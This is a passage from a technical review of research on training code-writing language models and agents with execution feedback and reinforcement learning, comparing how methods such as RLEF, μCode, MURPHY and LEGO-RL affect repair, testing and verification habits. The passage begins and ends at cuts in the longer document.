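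In one of the published rollouts, the model matched each repair to the feedback it received. The problem asks for the largest remainder that any two numbers in a given range can produce when one is divided by the other. The model's first program printed 13 for the range 8 to 26, where the answer is 12. After seeing this, the model wrote a loop that tried every divisor, which was correct but would have needed about two minutes on the largest case. When the harness reported that execution took too long, the model wrote a faster program that computed the best divisor directly.

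The control is flawed, though, because results from an unrelated problem are misleading as well as uninformative. A model that relies heavily on feedback may do worse with them than with none, so part of the measured gap could reflect the harm from misleading results rather than the benefit of real feedback.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) avoids this problem by using a blander placebo. It tested three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, without training them, on 290 cases where eight earlier attempts had all failed. Some retries showed the model its failed code with facts from the test run, while others replaced the facts with generic bullet points in the same layout. The real facts rescued a net 15 more cases than the placebo. But fresh attempts, made without seeing the failed code, rescued 26 cases, the same number as retries with the real facts. Retries that showed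 only the failed code did worse than fresh attempts, solving 7 cases that fresh attempts missed but missing 25 that they solved.

For these models, the facts from the test run roughly offset the harm of seeing their own failed code. The advantage over the placebo reversed in a small second sample, so it may not be robust. İşcan's result is a recent version of an older finding, which no longer held for larger models after RLEF training.

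### Does the loop weaken first attempts?

After RLEF, the 8B model's score on the CodeContests test set fell from 11.8 to 9.7 for separate attempts but rose for attempts with feedback. One explanation is that an outcome reward gives the model little incentive to write its first program carefully, because success on the third attempt earns as much as success on the first.

*MusaCoder* (2026), which describes a system for training models to write GPU code, argues that rewarding only the last or best attempt would encourage "weaker first-turn generation followed by heavy reliance" on feedback. The system therefore bases most of the reward on the first attempt and uses the later repairs as an additional signal.

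The evidence from RLEF itself is mixed. On the 117 validation problems, the 8B model's score for separate attempts rose from 9.4 to 16.2, and feedback then added only one more point. Gehring and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep by its validation score, which may have inflated that result. But the two-point drop on the test set amounts to only three or four of its 165 problems. It could well be noise, or a problem specific to the smaller model, since the 70B model's test score for separate attempts rose. When they pooled the two sets, the first programs of both trained models gave fewer wrong outputs but ran out of time more often.

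### Correct code in one step

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that rewarding a sequence of attempts is unnecessary. In their setting, the model submits a complete program each time, and earlier attempts don't affect whether that program is correct. A perfect programmer could therefore write a correct program after any history of failures. Jain and colleagues call this property one-step recoverability.

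In symbols, let x be the problem, s the history of attempts and feedback, and R(x, y) equal 1 if program y is correct and 0 if it isn't. The advantage of submitting y, compared with the best possible program, is

A*(s, y) = R(x, y) − max R(x, y′)

where the maximum runs over all programs y′. This is 0 for a correct program and −1 for a wrong one, so a mistake never costs more than one unit, however many attempts remain. The model can then learn by imitating good programs, without having to work out which early attempt led to which later success. If it makes errors at a rate ε over T attempts, Jain and colleagues show that its shortfall grows in proportion to εT. Where mistakes can make recovery harder, the worst case is εT².

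The μCode method collects rollouts and trains a verifier, a second model that scores programs. For each problem, it finds the highest-scoring program across all the rollouts and trains the coding model to produce that program from every state that occurred on the problem, including states after a failure. μCode therefore learns from execution feedback by imitation rather than from an outcome reward.

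The results are uneven. With three attempts and one program per attempt, μCode raised a 1B Llama model's score from 29.3 to 35.4 on HumanEval but lowered it from 38.9 to 37.9 on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. An 8B model improved from 58.9 to 62.3 on MBPP but fell from 60.4 to 57.9 on HumanEval. Scores rose further when the model wrote five candidates per attempt and one was selected using the public tests and verifier, but models without μCode training also got most of that increase. On MBPP, the 8B model scored 68.8 with μCode and 68.1 without it. The training set had only 374 problems, which may have limited the gains.

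One-step recoverability means that a correct program is always available, but a real model may not be able to find it. The perfect programmer in the argument doesn't need a second attempt, so feedback would be of no use to it. A real model may need the failure to discover that it misread the problem. In that case, a first program that exposes the misreading is more useful than one that fails without giving useful information.

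### Credit for a useful failure

*MURPHY* (2025) builds on that difference. When GRPO treats a sequence of attempts as one rollout, a first attempt that revealed the bug gets no more credit than one that was followed by a lucky rewrite. The paper's method, also called MURPHY, samples several repairs for each failed program, producing a tree of attempts. It then passes rewards back from the repairs to the programs they started from.

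The preferred version gives each program the highest reward found anywhere below it in the tree:

credit = max(own reward, best credit among its repairs)

For example, suppose program A passes 20% of the tests. One of its eight repairs passes everything, and the other seven still pass 20%. Program B passes 60%, and so do all its repairs. A receives a credit of 1 and B a credit of 0.6, so training favours A even though it passed fewer tests. An alternative rule averages a program's own reward with the mean reward of its repairs, which gives A only 0.25 and B 0.6. The first rule led to higher HumanEval scores, by about ten points for one of the two models compared and about one point for the other. Once the credits are assigned, ordinary GRPO compares programs that share the same starting point.

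The most demanding comparison used Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems chosen to limit overlap with training data. It included μCode and ReVeal, a method that also trains the model to write tests for its own code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt and within five attempts. The "repaired" columns show the difference between these two percentages, divided by the percentage that failed at first.

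| Training | Medium, first | Medium, five | Repaired | Hard, first | Hard, five | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 61.7 | 30% | 10.8 | 19.2 | 9% |
| GRPO over whole rollouts | 47.9 | 60.6 | 24% | 11.1 | 19.1 | 9% |
| μCode | 52.8 | 63.2 | 22% | 12.0 | 20.1 | 9% |
| ReVeal | 46.5 | 61.6 | 28% | 11.4 | 19.1 | 9% |
| MURPHY | 51.1 | 67.6 | 34% | 14.3 | 24.3 | 12% |

MURPHY has the best scores after five attempts, by more than four points at both difficulty levels. But its lead over the untrained model on medium problems is 5.8 points on the first attempt and 5.9 after five, so almost all of that lead comes from better first programs. The other three methods did not repair a larger share of their failures than the untrained model did. This comparison puts them at a slight disadvantage, because a model that solves more problems on the first attempt has harder ones left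 to repair. Still, a higher final score after training on the loop doesn't prove that the model has become better at debugging.

Qwen3-1.7B provides a cleaner comparison in the same paper, because it solved about the same share of MBPP problems on its first attempt with and without MURPHY (44.7% and 43.5%). After three attempts, the trained model reached 62.0% and the untrained one 53.9%, so the extra gain must come from better repairs. With OLMo-2, a 7B model, two of the training methods made results worse. After three attempts on HumanEval, the untrained model reached 46.0%, compared with 41.9% after GRPO over whole rollouts and 41.5% after μCode. MURPHY reached 52.2%, though again with a much better first attempt.

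In every comparison that *MURPHY* reports, models trained with MURPHY scored higher on first attempts than the untrained model. This was despite MURPHY rewarding a repairable failure as highly as an immediate success, which could encourage careless first attempts. The fall in first-attempt scores for RLEF's 8B model therefore looks less like a general consequence of training on the repair loop.

### Repair over successive rounds

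*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven released models up to four rounds of repair and found that the first two rounds brought most of the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate on MBPP, for example, rose from 63.8% to 86.8% after one round, then to 91.8%, 93.4% and 93.8%. On HumanEval, models eventually repaired about 77% of undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer. The same tests were used for both feedback and final scoring, so a program that handled only the tested cases would have counted as a repair.

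Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted a curve to this pattern:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

Debugging effectiveness can be modeled as E(t) = E₀e^(−λt), where E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, E₀ is that of the first attempt, and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 ÷ λ attempts, which is about 0.6 attempts for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Most models reportedly lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts.

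Repair success rates would fall over successive rounds even if the model's skill stayed constant, because easy bugs are fixed in the first round and later rounds face harder ones. "Losing capability" is therefore a questionable description of the decline. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) uses the harder remaining bugs to explain why GPT-4 gained almost nothing by the third attempt while a 7B Qwen model was still gaining at the fifth. But models also get stuck on their own failed approach. Adnan and Kuhn report that clearing the conversation and restarting at the right moment restores some of the lost effectiveness, which wouldn't happen if hard problems were the whole explanation.

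Training on the repair loop seems to delay the decline. Before RLEF, the 8B model usually did best with independent attempts. Afterwards, both models did best with rollouts of five attempts, although they had trained with a limit of three. Rollouts of ten attempts did no better for the same total number of programs. Training with more turns did not clearly help. A Qwen3-1.7B model trained with three turns of MURPHY scored 83.9% on HumanEval after three attempts, compared with 86.6% for one trained with two.

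Results from newer models still don't settle whether repair beats starting again. In Arimbur's comparison, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of HumanEval by repair and 90.9% with five independent attempts, while the weaker Llama 3.1 8B did better with independent attempts (79.9% against 76.8%). Repair always used fewer tokens. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), however, found that when reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote code, independent attempts consistently beat successive revisions, even when the revisions came with error messages. For Gemini, the advantage was largest on hard problems. HumanEval is easy for the models Arimbur tested, which may explain part of the disagreement.

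Reasoning models can revise their code before anyone runs it, so feedback may help them less. *S** (2025) reports that two rounds of debugging raised the score of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, only from 72.6 to 74.2. All these studies compare released models with each other, so they show how those models repair code now but not how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### From contest problems to repositories

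RLEF, μCode and MURPHY all train on self-contained problems with a short loop. Gehring and colleagues suggest further research on larger tasks, which a model would have to break into parts. According to *Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction* (2026), self-correction methods still treat each program as a single file to revise in isolation.

Repair is easier to learn on contest problems for three reasons. First, the model receives a relevant test with the correct answer, whereas a GitHub issue may describe a symptom and leave the agent to find or write a test that reproduces it. Second, the test output is brief and concerns the model's own program, while a large project can return hundreds of lines about failures that existed before the model changed anything. Third, the model can discard its program and write another, which is why one-step recoverability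 holds.

That last property doesn't hold for an agent in a repository. Its actions are single commands and edits, and their effects persist. If the agent has changed a function in five files or damaged a database, no single next action restores a correct state. Early mistakes can take several steps to undo, and the argument that imitation is enough no longer applies. Assigning credit to earlier actions becomes more important but also harder, because building a tree as MURPHY does would mean copying the whole environment at every failure.

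Unreliable feedback could also teach a model to disregard feedback altogether. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes a variant of RLEF in which the model predicts its program's output and uses the prediction in place of a real run. Poor predictions early in training could have this effect, so the method begins with real results. Training in repositories where tests fail at random or for unrelated reasons could presumably do the same.

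Direct evidence from repositories is limited. In LEGO-RL, training only slightly changed how often agents recovered from failed commands. Golubev and colleagues' agent made a large gain on SWE-bench Verified, but this could come from better repairs or better first edits, and MURPHY's results show how misleading it can be to assume better repairs. Training certainly has room to help, since repair rates varied widely among the agents that Luo and colleagues tested. The contest experiments establish that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use an error message it is given, but an agent in a repository usually has to produce that message itself by choosing what to run.

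## What agents check after training that they did not check before

In most of the training runs that researchers examined, agents that choose their own commands inspected and tested their work more at the end of training than at the start. The size of the increase depends on what researchers counted. In the most detailed count, agents reread edited files much more often and ran the tests moderately more often, but they solved tasks after a failed command about as often as before. A few cases that researchers read by hand also suggest that trained agents choose better tests, which may matter more than running more of them. None of these studies isolates execution feedback as the cause.

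### Rereading, testing and recovery

*LEGO-RL* reports the most detailed count of what agents do at the start and end of training. The study trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in the OpenHands SDK harness, with three passes through 2,699 repository tasks and a reward of 1 or 0. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4%. A script then scanned 420 rollouts from the start of training and 420 from the end for particular actions.

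| Behaviour | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file it has edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Files examined before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |
| Solves the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Malformed tool calls, as a share of all calls | 1.07% | 0.15% |

Rereading files changed the most, but it is a weak check because it doesn't run any code. In the page-count example, rereading the file would confirm that the model had added one in the intended place, but it would not show that adding one is wrong.

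Most rollouts already ran the test suite at the start of training, but the share that didn't fell by more than half, from 15.0% to 6.4%. Test runs also became more frequent when the same model trained in Claude Code. Agents more often reproduced the failure before changing the code, which gave them a test they knew the old code failed. At the end of training, though, nearly nine in ten rollouts still changed the code without first seeing it fail.

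The developers interpret the results to mean that training changed verification more than it changed recovery from errors. The figures support this for rereading, but less clearly for running tests, because 420 rollouts is a small sample. A rough calculation that treats the rollouts as independent puts the true change in running the test suite between 4.5 and 12.7 points and the change in recovery between −3.5 and +9.3 points, so recovery could have improved as much as testing did. The calculation also assumes that every rollout contained a failed command; if fewer did, the range for recovery is wider. Each sample is also smaller than one training batch of 512 rollouts and may cover only about fifty tasks, probably different ones at the start and end of training.

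The two measures also differ because an agent can reread a file whenever it chooses, while recovering from a failed command takes skill. A failed command can be anything from a mistyped path to a failing test, and a rollout counts as recovered if it eventually solves the task, by whatever route. The recovery figure is therefore weak evidence of how well agents use a test failure to find the right edit.

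In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern outside programming, in agents that did everyday office chores such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. They compared 100 rollouts from a model that had only imitated a stronger one with 100 from the same model after further reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning made the model read back what it had written more often and recover better from failed commands. Recovery was still the weakest of the abilities they measured, and they suspect that it may need dedicated data or training methods.

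The failures in LEGO-RL's validation runs show what the extra checking did not fix. The developers sorted the model's attempts at the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the first and last of 26 evaluations:

| Result of the attempt | First evaluation | Last evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 63.8% | 68.6% |
| Edited the right file without fixing the issue | 26.2% | 21.8% |
| Edited the wrong file | 6.4% | 3.0% |
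| Ran out of budget while repeating itself | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Made no edit | 1.6% | 0.8% |

A wrong fix in the right file was still by far the most common failure. Skipping tests can't explain most of these failures. If agents ran the test suite as often here as at the end of training, they skipped it in only 6.4% of attempts. Even if all of those attempts ended in wrong fixes, agents would have run the suite and still left a wrong fix in about 15% of all attempts.

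Attempts stuck in repetition more than tripled, from 8 tasks to 27. The script assigns this category based on repeated patterns, and the developers consider it less reliable than the categories based on which files the agent edited. Golubev and colleagues offer one explanation for why looping increases during training. They report that agents are often looping in rollouts that run past a length limit, so developers who exclude these rollouts from training, as Mehta and colleagues do, never penalize looping. That can't be the main reason here, because LEGO-RL kept rollouts that hit the turn or token limit and gave them the grader's reward.

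### Checks after the last edit

*CodeMidas* counts the distinct verification commands that an agent runs after its final edit to the codebase. These include project tests, one-line checks, temporary test programs and runs of the program itself.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 was trained on tasks made from open-source projects. The developers removed a working feature from each project and asked the agent to rebuild it. The first row below compares early and late training rollouts, and the others compare the first and last three checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on public benchmarks. ProgramBench tasks require the agent to write a whole program.

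| Tasks | Distinct checks after the last edit | Turns per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 2.03 → 2.53 | not given |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.80 → 0.96 | 37.3 → 50.1 |
| ProgramBench | 0.93 → 0.99 | 155.1 → 122.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 2.01 → 2.61 | 59.2 → 69.5 |

The average number of checks after the last edit rose only a little on SWE-bench Pro and ProgramBench and was still below one, so some rollouts ended with no check after that edit. These figures have no margins of error. The rise on Terminal-Bench was slightly larger than on the training tasks.

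This measure leaves out the most useful kind of check, a test run that exposes a bug. The agent edits the code in response, so that run no longer comes after the last edit and isn't counted. In the page-count example, an agent that runs the tests, sees the failure, rounds up instead and runs the same tests again scores 1. An agent that writes the correct code at once and tests it once also scores 1. The figures therefore describe how agents confirm their finished work, and they could stay the same even if agents got much better at finding bugs midway.

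*CodeMidas* also compares rollouts on the same validation task at the same stage of training. Rollouts in which the agent wrote and ran its own check passed 4.2 percentage points more often than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). Those in which it read more of the codebase before editing passed only 0.7 points more often (−1.9 to 3.7). Those in which it drafted more of the code in its reasoning before writing it to a file passed about 2 points more often, with an interval that just includes zero.

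The 4.2-point gap doesn't prove that the checks caused the successes, since agents may check more when an attempt is already going well. The pass rate on the validation tasks rose from 35.0% to 44.7% with training. Even if the checks caused the whole 4.2-point gap, and training had taken the model from never writing its own checks to always writing them, this would account for less than half of the rise. Most of the rise must have come from writing better code or from other habits. For example, reading before the first edit grew from 27.2 calls to 40.1, and the share of written code that had already appeared in the model's reasoning grew from 0.36 to 0.63.

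### Better tests in fewer steps

Counts like these don't measure how good the tests were. Mehta and colleagues examined the tests by reading attempts at the same task from before and after training. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks with the gated partial-credit reward and no imitation stage. The trained model did better on all six benchmarks they tried. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt.

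| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE (new features in existing projects) | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon (builds lasting several hours) | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Some of these gains are uncertain on their own. The 95% interval for SWE-Bench Pro runs from −0.2 to 9.7 points. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, and the model solved one before training and five after. The pooled gain across benchmarks is 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0, counting the two closely related versions of Terminal-Bench once.

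After training, the median rollout also fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3.

Before training, the model usually came close on the DeepSWE tasks it failed. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests of the requested feature, and 84% of failed attempts broke no existing behaviour. Often only one small problem was left to find, and a good check should help most in such cases. Mehta and colleagues describe four ways the untrained model missed the remaining problem that the trained model avoided.

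One error agents can make is losing track of a requirement during a task. In a task with 20 requirements, the eighteenth asked for two functions as methods of a particular object. The untrained model wrote both functions outside the object and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model made them methods of the object, as specified, and passed all 137.

Another testing mistake is to check only the cases the code already handles. One task asked for default parameter values in a language where functions can be named or unnamed. The specification required both forms, `func f(a = 1)` and `func (a = 1)`. The untrained model wrote code that handled only the unnamed form. Its tests could all pass because they used only that form, but the code failed both hidden test suites. The trained model first tested the named example from the specification, then unnamed functions, parameter lists spread over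 several lines, functions called as soon as they are defined, and other variants. Both models tested often, so a count of test runs might have shown no difference between them.

The third check is whether a change preserves existing behaviour. In one task, the agent had to stop a website's pages from jumping about as they loaded, without changing what visitors saw. The untrained model stopped the jumping partly by deleting two components, and judged the deletions harmless in its final review. The trained model listed what had to stay before it edited anything, and kept both components.

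The last is checking against an assumption. One task needed a spectral solver, a program that solves a differential equation by building the answer out of smooth waves. The problem had two dimensions, and the reference functions that could have confirmed an answer weren't available. The untrained model decided the problem was effectively one-dimensional and built a one-dimensional solver. It then checked the solver against reference data it had made under the same assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake.

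The trained model tested its solver with the method of manufactured solutions, a standard technique. It chose a two-dimensional answer, used algebra to work out which input would produce exactly that answer, and ran the solver on that input to see whether the answer came back. This exposed an instability in the solver before the model submitted it. In a similar case, the task was to write a program to decompress files, with no compressor available to make test files. The trained model wrote a compressor so that it could check whether its decompressor recovered the originals.

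These are the most informative examples in the literature of how checking changed, but they are weak evidence of how often it changed. They all come from tasks that the untrained model failed and the trained model solved, and in such pairs the trained model's checks will nearly always look better because its code turned out to be right. Mehta and colleagues don't report how often each behaviour occurred across all tasks, or look for cases where checking got worse after training. They also work for Surge AI, which sells the kind of training tasks they used and benefits if readers conclude that such tasks teach good engineering habits.

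This selection can hide many tasks that a model stopped solving after training, as an earlier study from the same company shows. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examined all 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that its model failed before training and solved after it. But the model's total rose by only about 42 tasks, from 20.5% to 26.3% of 731, so it must have failed about 35 tasks that it had solved before training. Someone who read only the before-and-after attempts at those 35 tasks might well conclude that training had made the model careless.

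### Other training runs

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes DeepSWE-Preview, an agent unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. Its developers trained it from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning, and its SWE-bench Verified score rose from 23% to 42%. They were surprised that it considered edge cases unprompted. In one rollout, after its script for reproducing the bug passes, the agent considers which other inputs might fail and writes a detailed script to try them. It then finds and runs the project's own tests. Together AI calls these observations anecdotes and does not report how often Qwen3-32B did the same before training.

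Its developers suggest that the reason is a training rule that ignored any rollout that ran out of context, steps or time, so an agent earned a reward only if it deliberately submitted its work. They argue that this encourages testing because the agent has to be confident before it submits. In their experiment, the rule helped to prevent the reward from collapsing during training, but they did not measure its effect on testing. Golubev and colleagues also warn that ignoring such rollouts can leave agents unpenalized for getting stuck in loops.

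Outcome rewards don't always produce much testing. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on repository tasks. After training on pass or fail alone, their measure of testing after an edit was 0.301. They also tried a second reward, for which the model judged which of its own failed attempts had made more useful progress. This raised the share of tasks solved but left the testing rate almost unchanged, at 0.311. That isn't surprising, since the instructions for comparing failed attempts dealt mostly with searching in the right place, gathering evidence and making plausible edits. Only the instructions for comparing successful attempts mentioned verifying the result, and the main version of the method didn't use them. Wu and colleagues give no rate from before training, so it's unclear whether training changed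 how much the models tested.

A tight turn limit may help explain the 45% fall in testing that Tang and colleagues saw. Their agent could take 60 turns, and the agents that Wu and colleagues trained could take 40. CodeMidas allowed 500 turns, and LEGO-RL allowed 200,000 tokens of context, enough for its rollouts to average 83 turns by the end of training. Checking increased in the two runs with looser limits, but the four runs also used different models, tasks and harnesses, so comparing them can't establish that the turn limit affected checking.

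### Longer rollouts contain more of everything

LEGO-RL's rollouts grew from an average of 46.6 turns to 83.1. An agent that takes nearly twice as many turns has more chances to run the tests, even if it is no more likely to run them on any given turn.

A simple model gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that every turn has the same small chance of containing a certain action, and that a share p of rollouts contain it at first. If rollouts become L times as long, the share that contain it becomes

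1 − (1 − p)^L

For LEGO-RL, L is 83.1 ÷ 46.6, or about 1.78.

| Behaviour | Start | End, predicted from length alone | End, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file it has edited | 73.6% | 90.7% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 96.6% | 93.6% |

On this estimate, rereading increased by more than the extra turns would produce, but running the test suite did not. The estimate is crude, because turns aren't interchangeable and some rollouts are far longer than others. Rollouts could also have become longer because the agent checks more. Still, the rise in test runs isn't evidence that the agent became more likely to test at each step. It may have learned to work for longer, testing as it goes. The user gets better-tested code either way, but if the agent only learned to work for longer, a tighter turn limit could undo the improvement.

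The CodeMidas figures give mixed evidence on whether agents run more final checks simply because their rollouts are longer. On SWE-bench Pro, turns increased by 34% and distinct final checks by only 20%, so there were fewer checks per turn. On Terminal-Bench, checks grew by 30% and turns by 17%. ProgramBench is the clearest exception to the length explanation, because its rollouts became 21% shorter while final checks increased. However, that increase, from 0.93 to 0.99, is too small to be strong evidence. The shorter rollouts in the Kimi study would be better evidence, but Mehta and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining steps were tests.

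### Training without any code tasks

The office-work study gives the strongest reason to doubt that execution feedback is responsible for the increase in testing. Ritchie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, none of them software tasks. The share of SWE-Bench Pro rollouts in which the agent ran a standard testing tool still rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. That increase is much larger than the one in LEGO-RL, although this model also had much more room to improve.

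The agent also tested earlier after training. Among rollouts with a test, the first test came 62% of the way through the agent's commands, compared with 71% before training. The agent edited a file after a test had passed in 12.9% of rollouts, up from 5.9%, which suggests that testing was becoming part of the work and not only a last step. The average change shrank from 416 added lines to 112.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that long tasks of any kind teach the same habits. In one of their office examples, a library task required matching a list of history books against records in several files. The untrained model built a list of 44 books from a partial reading of a spreadsheet and checked only that list. The trained model compared two views of the spreadsheet and confirmed that both contained the same 347 history authors before relying on them. In a programming example, the untrained model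 moved some functions and checked that they were available in their new location. The trained model also searched for code that still called them from the old location. Both tasks required checking the claim that mattered instead of one that was easy to confirm. These examples, too, come only from newly solved tasks.

Imitation is another possible explanation. Before the reinforcement learning, Ritchie and colleagues trained their model to imitate 3,000 successful office rollouts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and it may have picked up that model's habit of checking its work. They measured behaviour only before the first stage and after the second, so we can't tell which stage mattered. Their reward also came from a program that inspected the finished files, much as hidden tests inspect finished code. Their result does show that a large rise in testing doesn't require training on code tasks.

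The LEGO-RL, Kimi and DeepSWE-Preview runs had no imitation stage, so reinforcement learning must account for those changes, but it combines several possible causes. The agent reads test output as it works, receives a reward from hidden tests, practises on long tasks and becomes familiar with a harness. To separate these, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, let only some run code during training, and then count how often each copy runs tests when all are free to do so. They would also need to repeat each training run, because chance may account for part of the changes. LEGO-RL ran each of its main setups only once because of the cost, and the Kimi and office-work results also come from single runs.

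### New ability or steadier use

Most of the checks that agents make after training are ones they could already make. LEGO-RL's model ran the test suite in 85% of rollouts before training. Training mostly made the model check its work more consistently, and it may also have made the model more consistent at solving tasks it could already solve.

LEGO-RL's developers counted how often eight attempts at the same task included at least one success, and how often all eight succeeded. From these two figures one can work out the whole distribution:

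| Successes in eight attempts | First third of training | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% of tasks | 12.1% |
| One to seven | 54.9% | 48.5% |
| All eight | 28.3% | 39.4% |

The agent mainly became more consistent: the share of tasks it solved on every attempt rose by 11.1 points, while the share it solved at least once (pass@8) rose by 4.7 points, from 83.2% to 87.9%. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the tasks, because the first and last thirds of the run were also the first and third passes through the same tasks.

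Even the smaller rise may not reflect new ability. If a model solves a task in 5% of its attempts, eight attempts will all fail about 66% of the time, and the task will look too hard for the model. If training raises the success rate to 20%, all eight will fail only 17% of the time. Pass@8 would go up a lot, even though the model could already solve the task before training. Researchers need many more attempts per task to distinguish new ability from more frequent success on tasks the model could already solve.

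Golubev and colleagues' agent improved more evenly. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11% to 39% with one attempt and from 31.0% to 58.4% with ten, so the trained agent did better with one attempt than the original did with ten. But the original often failed because it got the format of its commands wrong, and the final agent also had a longer context and more turns. The fairest comparison is between the model after its imitation stage and the model after the first stage of reinforcement learning, with the same context limit. Between those stages, the score rose by 15.2 points with one attempt and 11.6 with ten, so much of the gain remained when both models had ten attempts.

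Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, reports that reinforcement learning gave tool-using agents an advantage over the original model that grew with the number of attempts each was allowed. Earlier researchers had found that for models that only reason, the advantage on mathematics problems disappeared with enough attempts. Imitation training on the same data reduced what the model could solve. Zhai attributes the gain from reinforcement learning to tasks that require the agent to combine several steps, which the original model couldn't do by itself.

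For long tasks, the distinction between ability and reliability may not be sharp. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole task in about 1% of attempts. If checking raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete the task in about 36% of attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

The Kimi results are consistent with this, because the untrained model usually had most of the feature working. But Mehta and colleagues ran each model only once per task in most of their comparisons, so we don't know whether the untrained model would have written a two-dimensional check in at least one of ten attempts at the spectral solver.

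## Whether agents that test more solve more

How much an agent tests is a poor guide to whether it solves the task. Among leading models from late 2025, one of the best wrote almost no test files, while some weaker ones wrote them on nearly every task. When researchers made the same model test more or less, its costs often changed a lot, but the effect on its success was small or uncertain. So a rise or fall in test runs during training doesn't by itself show that a model got better or worse at checking its work.

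### Six models in a simple harness

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 3,000 came from a public leaderboard, where six models had each attempted all 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. The harness's instructions include one sentence recommending that the model test edge cases, and otherwise leave testing up to the model. Chen and colleagues counted how often each model created a new Python test file.

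| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks with a new test file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% |

The three models that solved the most tasks wrote test files less often than the three that solved the fewest. Six models are too small a sample, and differ in too many other ways, to show that writing tests does harm. Each model's rate differed little between solved and unsolved tasks. DeepSeek had the largest gap, writing test files on 92.3% of the tasks it solved and 82.5% of those it failed.

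### Checking without a test file

Writing a test file is only one way to check code. Chen and colleagues counted only files whose names followed a common pattern for tests, such as starting with "test". They left out one-line commands and runs of the project's existing tests. By this measure, the model in the page-count example wrote no tests, although it found its mistake by running the existing ones.

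GPT-5.2 probably tested less than the other models, but not as little as the 2.4% suggests. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted calls to standard testing tools in 7,745 public attempts. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.2 averaged 2.0 calls per task and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 10.5. The GPT-5.2 figure covers only 115 attempts, while every other model in that harness had at least 485. If the missing attempts contained no test runs, GPT-5.2's true average is lower.

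*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed count, using a language model to label every command in about 154,000 attempts. The labels separate throwaway checks, including one-line commands, from runs of the project's own test suite. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Opus used most of its late commands to run the project's suite, while Gemini relied on throwaway checks until near the end. In most attempts (70% and 77%), both models wrote their whole code change in a single edit, so any tests they ran afterwards in those attempts led to no further changes to the code.

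Many of the new test files contain little automatic testing. Across the five models that wrote enough files to compare, Chen and colleagues found 44,196 print statements and 8,796 assertions, which stop the program with an error if a condition is false. In each model's files, at least 70% of the print statements showed a concrete value, such as a function's result.

The likely reason is that an assertion needs an expected answer, and a model still working out how unfamiliar code behaves may not have one. A print shows the model what the code does without needing an expected answer. But if a bug makes the page count for 20 results 3 instead of 2, a script that prints the count ends normally, and the model catches the bug only if it notices that 3 is wrong. An assertion that the count equals 2 would stop the script with an error.

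### Why failed attempts contain more test runs

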